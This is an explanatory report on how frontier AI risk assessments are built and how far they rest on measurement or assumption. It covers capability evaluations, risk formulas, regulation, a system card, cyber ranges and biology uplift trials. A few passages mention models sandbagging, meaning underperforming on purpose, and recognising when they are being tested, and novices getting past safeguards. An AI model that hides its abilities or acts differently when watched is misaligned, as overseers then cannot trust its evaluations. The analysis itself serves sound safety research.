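# Grounding AI Risk Assessments in Empirical Evidence

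## What goes into an AI risk assessment?

An AI risk assessment estimates how likely an AI system is to contribute to serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, carry out these assessments before release, and governments have begun to require them. The assessments focus on rare but very large harms: biological or chemical attacks, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and damage that an AI system causes by acting outside its instructions.

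AI risk assessment is difficult because the events it concerns are rare. An engineer assessing a nuclear plant can often start from a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in a defined population and period (for example, valve failures per thousand valves per year). AI developers have few such records. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice among the large developers that belong to this industry body, describes their estimates as mostly qualitative and reports that any numbers often come from consulting experts. Critics complain that developers assume or guess too many of the inputs and measure too few. Judging that complaint requires knowing what the inputs are and considering each one separately.

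### From threat model to decision

An assessment starts with a threat model, which is a stated causal path from an AI system, through an actor and a series of steps, to a specified harm. "Four people with undergraduate biology degrees use a model to get past laboratory problems that would otherwise stop them, and release a known pathogen in a city" is closer to a threat model than "Terrorists might misuse chatbots", which is too vague to count, because it names who acts, what they lack and where the model makes up for it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts begin with a catastrophe and ask how AI could help to bring it about, or begin with something a model can do and ask where it might lead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a research organisation that tests AI models, lists three threat models as the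 most common: help with biological weapons, cyber offence, and AI that automates AI research.

The developer uses the threat model to decide what to test. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, not an estimate of the harm it will cause. Evaluations range from sets of automatically marked questions, which are the quickest, to studies of people doing laboratory work, which are the slowest. Because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon, evaluators often use a proxy task, which is a safe or simplified substitute. They also need to take care with capability elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and computation to bring out a model's best performance. A model that fails after one careless prompt may succeed with better tools, and a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge.

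The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several ways developers can argue from test scores to a conclusion about danger. The easiest is to compare the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that it is safe enough too. If the new model does better, the developer can look for a bottleneck, an ability that experts think the attack requires and that the would-be attackers lack. For example, if novices are held back by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, a model that cannot supply that skill leaves the bottleneck in place, even if it has extensive knowledge of biology. This reasoning depends heavily on the experts having picked the right bottleneck. A threat simulation depends on it less, because people attempt a long stretch of the attack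 path in simulated form, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare the two groups' success rates.

The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or restrict the model. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain such thresholds, with important differences in wording. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent refers to help for attackers that results in additional *expected harm* at severe scale. Tests can show, at least roughly, whether a model helps novices, but they can't by themselves establish expected harm, because that also depends on how many people want to carry out such attacks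 and how often they try.

The next step, in principle, is to estimate likelihood and severity. Some developers' frameworks skip this step and attach a set of safeguards to the threshold, which apply automatically once it is crossed. In these frameworks, the developer already made a judgement about likelihood when it chose where to put the threshold. Other frameworks call for a second assessment of the overall risk with safeguards in place.

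The last step is to decide whether to release the model, release it with safeguards, limit who may use it, or stop. METR counts nine of the twelve policies as including conditions for halting deployment and eight as including conditions for halting development. How much risk is acceptable is a question of values, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers cannot settle it alone.

### Hazard, risk and the basic formula

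Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a source of possible harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses this definition of risk, from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, instead of the broader one in ISO 31000, a general management standard. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so it can include opportunities.

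For AI, the hazard is what a model can do. A model's detailed knowledge of pathogens is a hazard whether or not anyone with bad intentions ever asks for it. Suppose a company first offers a model only through its own website, with filters and account checks, and later publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). The hazard stays the same, but the risk rises because anyone can now run the model and remove the filters. Capability evaluations measure hazard, so they are only part of a risk assessment.

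The rest of the distance is, at its simplest, a multiplication:

*expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success*

Each quantity on the right is a risk factor. Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Twenty groups in the world want to carry out a certain kind of attack. Each makes 0.5 attempts a year, or one every two years, which gives ten attempts a year in all. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a success causes 1,000 casualties. Then

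20 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 casualties a year.

"Expected" means the long-run average, which no single year will match. With ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, about one year in ten brings a thousand casualties and the rest pass without a successful attack. A decade without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

If an AI model doubles the groups' chance of success to 2%, the expected harm also doubles, to 200 casualties a year. The original 100 is the baseline risk, the estimated harm if attackers do not use the AI system in question. Uplift is the change in what the groups can achieve with AI compared with the same groups without it, and here it accounts for the other 100 casualties. AI could also raise a different factor, by leading more groups to attempt attacks or by making each successful attack more harmful. Because the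 factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them causes a tenfold error in the result, even if the other three were measured carefully.

An average success rate can also hide differences between groups. If two of the twenty groups are skilled and succeed 10% of the time, while the other eighteen are novices who never succeed, the baseline is still 100 casualties a year, all caused by the skilled groups. A model that raises the novices' chance of success from zero to 1%, without helping the skilled groups, adds 90 casualties a year. That is nearly as many as doubling every group's chances would add, which explains why so many thresholds mention novices. The chance of success is also a product, because an attack has several stages. Three stages with chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, each given success at the one before, give an overall chance of 1%. Perfect help with the easiest stage can at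 most double that chance, while raising the hardest stage from 10% to 50% multiplies it by five, which is why assessors look for bottlenecks.

The same formula works for AI systems acting outside their instructions if actors are replaced with running systems, and attempts with opportunities to do damage. Models used for real estimates have more parts and use ranges instead of single values, but they need the same kinds of input.

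Developers disagree on which baseline to subtract. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and in mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed baseline of 2023 for its initial assessments. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a new model with whatever was already available, which in Meta's case explicitly included other companies' frontier models. A fixed baseline becomes outdated as the world changes for other reasons, while a moving one permits what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". In the invented example, if five successive models each raise the chance of success by a tenth over what attackers already had, expected casualties rise from 100 to 161 a year, even though each release looks modest compared with the one before it.

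### Where an input comes from

Take the 1% chance of success in the example. An analyst could have got it in four ways.

The analyst could have measured the 1% success rate directly, by counting real attempts and successes, or on a proxy task, by counting how many volunteers complete a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles the dangerous one. She could have asked specialists, ideally through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from them. Or she could have assumed it, because the formula needs a number there and 1% seemed reasonable. The figure looks the same in the final table in every case, so readers have to ask where it came from.

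Many inputs to an AI risk assessment combine measurement with assumption. A test score or an incident count is a risk indicator, something observable that helps to estimate a risk factor, but getting from the indicator to the estimate takes a further step. For example, if 20% of volunteers finish a harmless version of a dangerous procedure, an expert may use judgement to estimate what share of real attackers would finish the real one, and may simply assume that the attackers resemble the volunteers. Citing only the measurement would then make the estimate seem better supported than it is.

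The best way to assess uplift is a human uplift study, an experiment that measures how AI affects what people can do. It is usually a randomized controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that may use the AI model or a control group that works without it, typically with ordinary internet access, and then compare the results. Randomization ensures that the groups differ only by chance in skill, motivation and everything else, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the AI. If participants chose their own group, the more motivated ones might choose the AI, and the researchers would mistake the effect of motivation for an effect of the model.

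When success is rare, a trial needs many participants. If five of 100 people succeed without AI and ten of 100 succeed with it, the success rate appears to double, as in the example above. But even if the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, roughly one time in five.

A trial can be flawless on all these points and still have low external validity, which is the extent to which its results hold for other people, settings and models. Paid students in a supervised laboratory, who are given their materials and have nothing to hide, are in a very different position from a secret group that must obtain its supplies without attracting attention. The students may also have used a model that its developer has since replaced.

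### Who has to produce these assessments

The practice was voluntary at first. Companies started publishing frameworks for severe risks in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025. Companies still write and revise their own policies, but part of the content is now backed by law.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety and external evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act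 Investigatory Powers*. Providers can choose to comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, which describe hazard, and may add estimates of risk. Providers keep wide discretion over method. As a result, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that regulators struggle to compare different companies' biological evaluations. The AI Office is also acquiring some capacity of its own and has engaged a consortium to model cyber threats and assess models on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

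California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds, and to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) reports that the law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood, so developers have to decide for themselves how probable an attack must be before the risk is "material".

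New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also assess catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models and send summaries of these assessments to the state. Under current guidance, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Civil penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. A similar Illinois law, which adds independent compliance audits, also takes effect at the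 start of 2027.

Congress had passed no comprehensive federal AI law by early December 2026. The pending FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would stop states from adding substantive requirements of their own on how AI developers report incidents, disclose risks and submit to outside audits. One of its two sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though the revised text has not yet appeared.

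## Which parts of current assessments are assumed?

Developers run many tests before they release a model, but critics argue that a test result supports a conclusion about danger only if several other assumptions are also true. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out to list these assumptions in *Declare and Justify*, which they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

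### What evaluators take for granted

Barnett and Thiergart focus mainly on cases where a model fails its proxy tasks and the developer infers that it is unlikely to be dangerous. This inference assumes that the evaluators thought of every relevant threat, chose valid proxies, and brought out the model's full ability.

Assessments assume that their list of threats is complete, but it may not be. A team might test whether a model can write malware but never test whether it can talk an employee into giving up a password, and good results on the first test wouldn't rule out the second risk. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle justify the assumption for misuse by people, since they need only think of everything that attackers would think of. Barnett and Thiergart consider that hard when the attacker is a well-resourced state. The assumption is even harder to justify for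 AI systems acting on their own, because a system might find a way to cause harm that no human has considered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

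A proxy task can show that a model is safe only if a model that fails at it must also fail at the dangerous task. Suppose evaluators use "write a new exploit" as a proxy for "break into a company". A model that cannot write exploits could still break in with a stolen password, so evaluators who overlook that route would be falsely reassured. Proxies can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, when it does well on a simplified task but would fail at the real one. That error leads to unnecessary safeguards.

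Capability elicitation can fall short as well. To assess misuse, evaluators need to bring out only as much ability as attackers could, and they can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose those advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. When they assess a model acting on its own, they have no human attacker to compare against and must get close to the limit of what the model can do. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This has become harder to dismiss since 2024. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily sandbagging, but evaluators can no longer assume that it behaves the same way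 outside the test.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that it failed with those prompts, tools and amount of computation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds.

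Their best example comes from cybersecurity. In the original run of the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (programming errors that let data spill past the memory reserved for it). A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better tools without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. Taking 5% as the model's ability would therefore have underestimated it by a factor of at least 14.

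Having too few runs is a smaller problem. If a model fails all ten runs of a test, its true success rate under those conditions could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. More runs would lower that limit, but only for the same prompts and tools. Even a thousand failures with the original CyberSecEval set-up would not have shown what a model could do with Naptime's tools.

Lower bounds also have limits. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but its score may not predict how it would perform in real attacks, which do not come from a standard set.

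A failed test still has some value. If a skilled team with plenty of time and money can't get dangerous help out of a model, an amateur will probably fail too, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can likely outperform amateurs. The result is less reassuring against more capable attackers, and it becomes less reassuring over time because people keep inventing better tools for models that are already in use.

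### Forecasting the next model

Developers also want warning about models they have not yet built. A model could be dangerous during training or internal use, so waiting to test the finished product may be too late. Developers usually look for precursor capabilities, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of basic programming, which a model will probably master before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. If the current model lacks the precursor, developers assume they can safely make the next model somewhat more powerful.

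This works only if the precursor comes first, and early enough. Suppose a developer tests its models at every fourfold increase in training computation. The precursor appears just after one test, and the dangerous ability appears when computation has doubled. The evaluators find both at the next scheduled test. More frequent testing would help in that case, but not if a single underlying improvement produced both abilities together, or if the dangerous ability did not need the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody has a method for predicting the size of the gap between the two abilities, or even for establishing that there is one.

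Forecasters must also track everything that improves models, including data, algorithms and training methods as well as computation, and they need a record of accurate predictions. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart found no such record.

They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. They say development should stop if the justifications are inadequate. They also believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so this rule would probably halt much frontier development today. However, a regulator could require developers to list their assumptions without accepting that development should stop when one is not adequately justified.

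### From test scores to thresholds and risk

Even if evaluators measured a model's abilities perfectly, a developer would still have to set thresholds for when those abilities are dangerous enough to require action. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) examined how companies set these thresholds for cyberattacks and described many of the thresholds as "weakly connected to empirical evidence".

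Companies use terms such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" without defining them, and often don't make clear what they are comparing the model with. Some don't specify whether they are assessing the model alone or its use by a novice or an expert. Jackson and colleagues also object to treating a threshold as a yes-or-no line, because a model just below it then counts as "safe" and one just above it as "risky", even though the probability of harm may be almost the same. They think companies pay too much attention to spectacular new attacks and too little to familiar ones, such as phishing, that AI might make cheaper and more common.

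A few companies use numerical thresholds. Magic, a developer of coding models, set its threshold partly at a tenfold fall in the cost of discovering new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure. In its early framework, OpenAI suggested that a model might count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but it later removed the figure, for reasons unknown to Jackson and colleagues. With numbers like these, outsiders can check whether a model has crossed the threshold, but they can't tell why the threshold is tenfold rather than threefold. To explain that, a company would have to say how much risk it is prepared to accept, and all twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining this.

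The remaining step is to convert test results into risk. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2026 and found limited guidance on how to do this. Suppose a new model scores 60% on a set of hacking problems, and the previous model scored 40%. The chance that a real attack succeeds might rise by half. It might double if the extra problems include the step attackers find hardest, or stay the same if attackers never lacked this skill. We can't tell which from the score alone. The score may also be unreliable, since Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompting can change results.

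One way to deal with such doubts is to leave a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice calls for one, to allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that attackers get round, and later improvements in the model. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often fail to include one.

### The argument against probabilities of catastrophe

Some critics go further and reject estimating certain risks altogether. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI well enough to base government policy on it. They see only three ways to justify such a number to a sceptic.

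The first is induction from past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. AI has never caused an extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They describe the quality of reference classes as a matter of degree. Coin tosses have excellent ones, car accidents have good ones, political crises have debatable ones, and AI extinction is further down the scale.

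The second is deduction from a trusted theory. For example, scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics relates the size of asteroids to how often they strike, so scientists can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor show that forecasters' records can't be used to decide whose estimates to trust when the events are very rare.

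They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every very small risk. Call this floor ε, so ε = 0.01. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events. On those events F's average score is better by roughly ε, using a standard scoring rule based on logarithms, so over all events F's advantage is about ε². Luck causes the average score over N events to vary by about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to show, that variation has to be well below ε², which requires N to be of the order of

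1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000 forecasts.

Under the Brier score, another common scoring rule, the number is about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore overstate tiny risks a thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue politically that restricting AI development would have significant drawbacks, and that a government in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty also applies to their own position, since they are confident that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. Someone who thinks that exposing the public to danger also requires justification would divide the burden differently, and no forecasting data could settle that disagreement.

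### Does it apply to narrower risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against forecasts of extinction but accept forecasts of more ordinary things, such as benchmark results and economic effects. Most company assessments cover risks in between, such as large cyberattacks or biological attacks, which are much less exotic than extinction but still rare.

Analysts can measure only some of the factors in the basic formula for these risks. Cyber analysts can count past intrusions and add up losses, and biologists can count how many volunteers complete a laboratory procedure. But nobody can count the groups that would try to release a pathogen if doing so became easier. Analysts have to use their judgement to guess that number, and the final estimate is no more reliable than the guess.

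A developer can still compare two models without knowing how many groups would try to cause harm, because doubling the chance of success has the same proportional effect whether there are five groups or five hundred. The comparison helps the developer decide whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, but it can't show whether the resulting level of harm is acceptable. The developer also has to assume that a more helpful model would not lead more groups to try.

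Estimating the frequency of billion-dollar cyberattacks from thousands of minor ones is riskier than estimating the frequency of large asteroid impacts from small ones, because attackers choose their targets and change their methods, and AI may be altering the process that produced the data. Forecasts also remain hard to score. By Narayanan and Kapoor's rough formula, it would take about 10,000 forecasts to expose a forecaster who never goes below 10%. That is far fewer than 100 million, but still more than most forecasters will ever make.

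In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt methods from nuclear power and aerospace. They ask assessors to choose broad probability bands, such as "between one in a thousand and one in a hundred", and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Multiplying three bands that each span a factor of ten gives a range that spans a factor of a thousand. That can still be enough for a decision if even the top of the range is tolerable, or if even the bottom is not. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably want to see the evidence behind the bands, but they too ask forecasters to explain their process.

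### One system card, claim by claim

Companies usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, opens with an executive summary. The table below sorts claims from that summary by the support Anthropic gives for them there: direct measurement, a proxy, judgement or assumption. "Assumed" means that the claim depends on something further being true.

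| Claim | Type of input | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 equals or beats two earlier models on every cyber test reported | Measured | The scores themselves |
| There is no indication that it can develop novel offensive cyber capabilities | Proxied, assumed | Test results, and the assumption that testers brought out its full ability |
| Anthropic treats it as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Judged | A decision about which category to apply |
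| It is not able to help in the same way with novel weapons (CB-2) | Proxied, judged | Results close to those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and a view about which weaknesses are disqualifying |
| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development | Measured, judged | Internal measures of pace, and an estimate of the pace without AI |
| It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Judged | Staff opinion, with external tests that point the same way |
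| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Judged | An assessment from August 2026, expressed in a word |
| Testers found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, a way round the safeguards | Measured, assumed | The search itself, and the assumption that attackers will not search better |
| Without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested | Measured | Observed behaviour in simulated work |

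Only claims about how models behave in tests rest on measurement alone. Every claim about whether the model is dangerous, or safe enough, also requires judgement or an assumption. None of the nine contains an estimate of how many attackers there are, how often they try or how much damage they would do, so the nine cannot be combined into an estimate of expected harm.

Anthropic bases its claim about novel weapons partly on a comparison between models. Its staff had already decided that certain weaknesses disqualified Mythos 5.1 from the higher category, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. If those weaknesses turn out not to matter to real weapon-makers, Anthropic will have been wrong about both models for the same reason. For the claim about pace, Anthropic can measure how fast its staff work now, but nobody can observe how fast they would have worked over the same months without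 AI.

Anthropic published the result in the last row even though it is unflattering, which makes its reporting more credible. The result also means that safety depends more on the production safeguards.

Other developers word their conclusions differently, and the wording affects how much evidence they need. According to thezvi, OpenAI determined in November that GPT-6.2 Astra *meets* its highest threshold for cyber capabilities. A lower bound on the model's capabilities is enough to support that conclusion, because the model only has to demonstrate the ability. According to thezvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety assessment of its newest model could not *rule out* various thresholds. Ruling them out would require an upper bound, which Barnett and Thiergart say tests cannot provide.

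### A simulated network attack

One example shows the gap between a strong test result and an estimate of damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Ordinary hacking problems test skills in isolation, while a range requires a model to chain many steps together, as a real attacker would. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it.

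In May 2026 AISI reported that a new checkpoint (a later saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in six of ten runs, up from three for an earlier version. The difference is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But the new checkpoint also completed a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had solved before.

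AISI therefore measured how often one model, with a generous budget, takes over one small, undefended network after somebody has already got it inside. To get from there to damage in the real world, an analyst has to make further assumptions:

- Attackers can use the model, or one like it, without its safeguards.
- They can get into a network in the first place.
- The attack still works when defenders are watching. On the range a model that fails can simply start again, and at 60% per run it would succeed at least once in three tries 94% of the time. On a real network the first failure might alert the security team.
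- Attackers choose targets that resemble the range, and not much larger or better-protected networks.
- People with the necessary access want to cause serious harm, and try to do so with some regularity.
- Taking over the network leads to damage. A company with good backups might recover in a day, while a hospital might have to turn patients away.

Some invented numbers show how much these assumptions matter. Suppose attackers get in 5% to 50% of the time, active defence leaves them with 5% to 50% of the success they had on the range, and a takeover leads to serious damage 20% to 80% of the time. With the measured 60%, the chance of serious damage per attempt is between

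0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.03% and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 12%.

The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. With only ten runs, the true success rate on the test range could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but that is only a factor of about three, so another hundred runs would hardly narrow the final estimate. The estimate also leaves out how many attackers there are and whom they choose to attack.

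### What harder ranges have added

AISI acknowledged part of this gap. In May, it concluded that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended enterprise systems, as Help Net Security reported in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The latest models had also saturated AISI's test environment, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that evaluators can no longer tell how much better they are getting. The score is then only a lower bound on the models' capability, and forecasts that extend the trend become unreliable.

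AISI responded with harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. These results rule out the suspicion, reasonable in May, that models succeeded only because the designers had left them a path to find.

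Several of the other assumptions remain. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network was small, ran older patches and had no security team responding to the attack, and that a misconfiguration helped the models. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An unrealistic test can therefore understate the danger to poorly protected companies and overstate it for well-protected ones. Zero Energy is also already less useful for comparing models, because two of them solve it every time and it cannot show which is better.

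### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that they make cautious assumptions on purpose. Anthropic says it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of Opus 5.5's cyber abilities, accepting that this would block some harmless requests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training and accepts slower releases as a result. If Anthropic treats a model as able to help with known weapons and it turns out not to be, the result is some unnecessary precautions.

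This works well for assumptions that err in a known direction, such as treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. It works less well for assuming that testers searched as well as attackers will, or that the list of threats is complete, because if either assumption is wrong, the risk is higher than the developer thinks. A wide margin on the listed threats doesn't cover a threat that evaluators missed. Caution can also make an estimate useless if analysts apply it everywhere. Setting each of three factors at triple its best guess makes their product 27 times the best estimate, so a developer can't easily distinguish a serious risk from a minor one.

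The other part of the reply is that outsiders can criticise an assumption once a developer has stated it. Wisakanto and colleagues make this a central reason for documenting assumptions, and Barnett and Thiergart asked for the same thing, so critics and defenders of risk estimates agree on this point. The more precisely a developer states an assumption, the easier it is to criticise. Anthropic names a doubling of pace as its criterion for AI research, so an outsider can ask how it estimated the pace without AI and dispute the answer, whereas the claim that the risk from misalignment is "low" includes no such figure to dispute.

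## What have controlled trials with people found?

Concern about AI and biological weapons grew as models began to outscore specialists on written tests. The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of questions about practical laboratory problems in virology. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares report that the leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own specialities.

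The marking makes this gap look wider than it might otherwise. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, who used the same test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), explain that each question lists four to ten statements and that a candidate must pick out all the true ones. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) On a question with five statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, and someone who manages 85% will get it right about 44% of the time. A model can therefore score twice as high as a virologist while being only somewhat more reliable on each statement.

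Still, the model did better than 94% of the virologists, so it clearly has knowledge that would be useful in a laboratory. But the score doesn't measure whether an untrained person could get that knowledge out of the model, notice when the model is wrong, and do the work by hand. Researchers need human uplift studies to test that.

At least nine controlled trials of AI help with biology were public by mid-2026. Only two took place in a laboratory. In the others, people wrote plans, made predictions or answered questions.

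### Trials with written work

OpenAI ran an early trial in 2024, when GPT-4 was its best model, with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students with some training in biology. It compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. All participants answered questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and that of the students' answers by 0.25 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND, an American research organisation, published a similar exercise the same year and found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. RAND's exercise had only 15 teams, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Both studies used models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

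Amazon has since run a much larger planning trial, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The researchers recruited 527 people with little specialist training, about 140 of whom worked on biology tasks, and asked experts to grade their plans without knowing who had used the model. They found no material uplift for biological weapons, but they did find it for radiological weapons, which led Amazon to add safeguards and test again.

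"No material uplift" is a weaker finding than "no uplift". Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. A modest but real gain would not count. Nobody could carry out the plans, so the grades are experts' judgements of what would have worked. Gupta and colleagues don't name the model, which Amazon had not released at the time, so outsiders can't compare it with today's best models.

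The largest gains from AI have been on problems with known answers. Zhang and colleagues, mainly at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten of the novices had backgrounds outside science and engineering and alternated between working with AI and without it over two months, so the researchers could compare each person's results in the two conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with AI or without. Those using AI could choose among several leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

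Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Experts had also attempted four of the question sets, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and no access to AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four.

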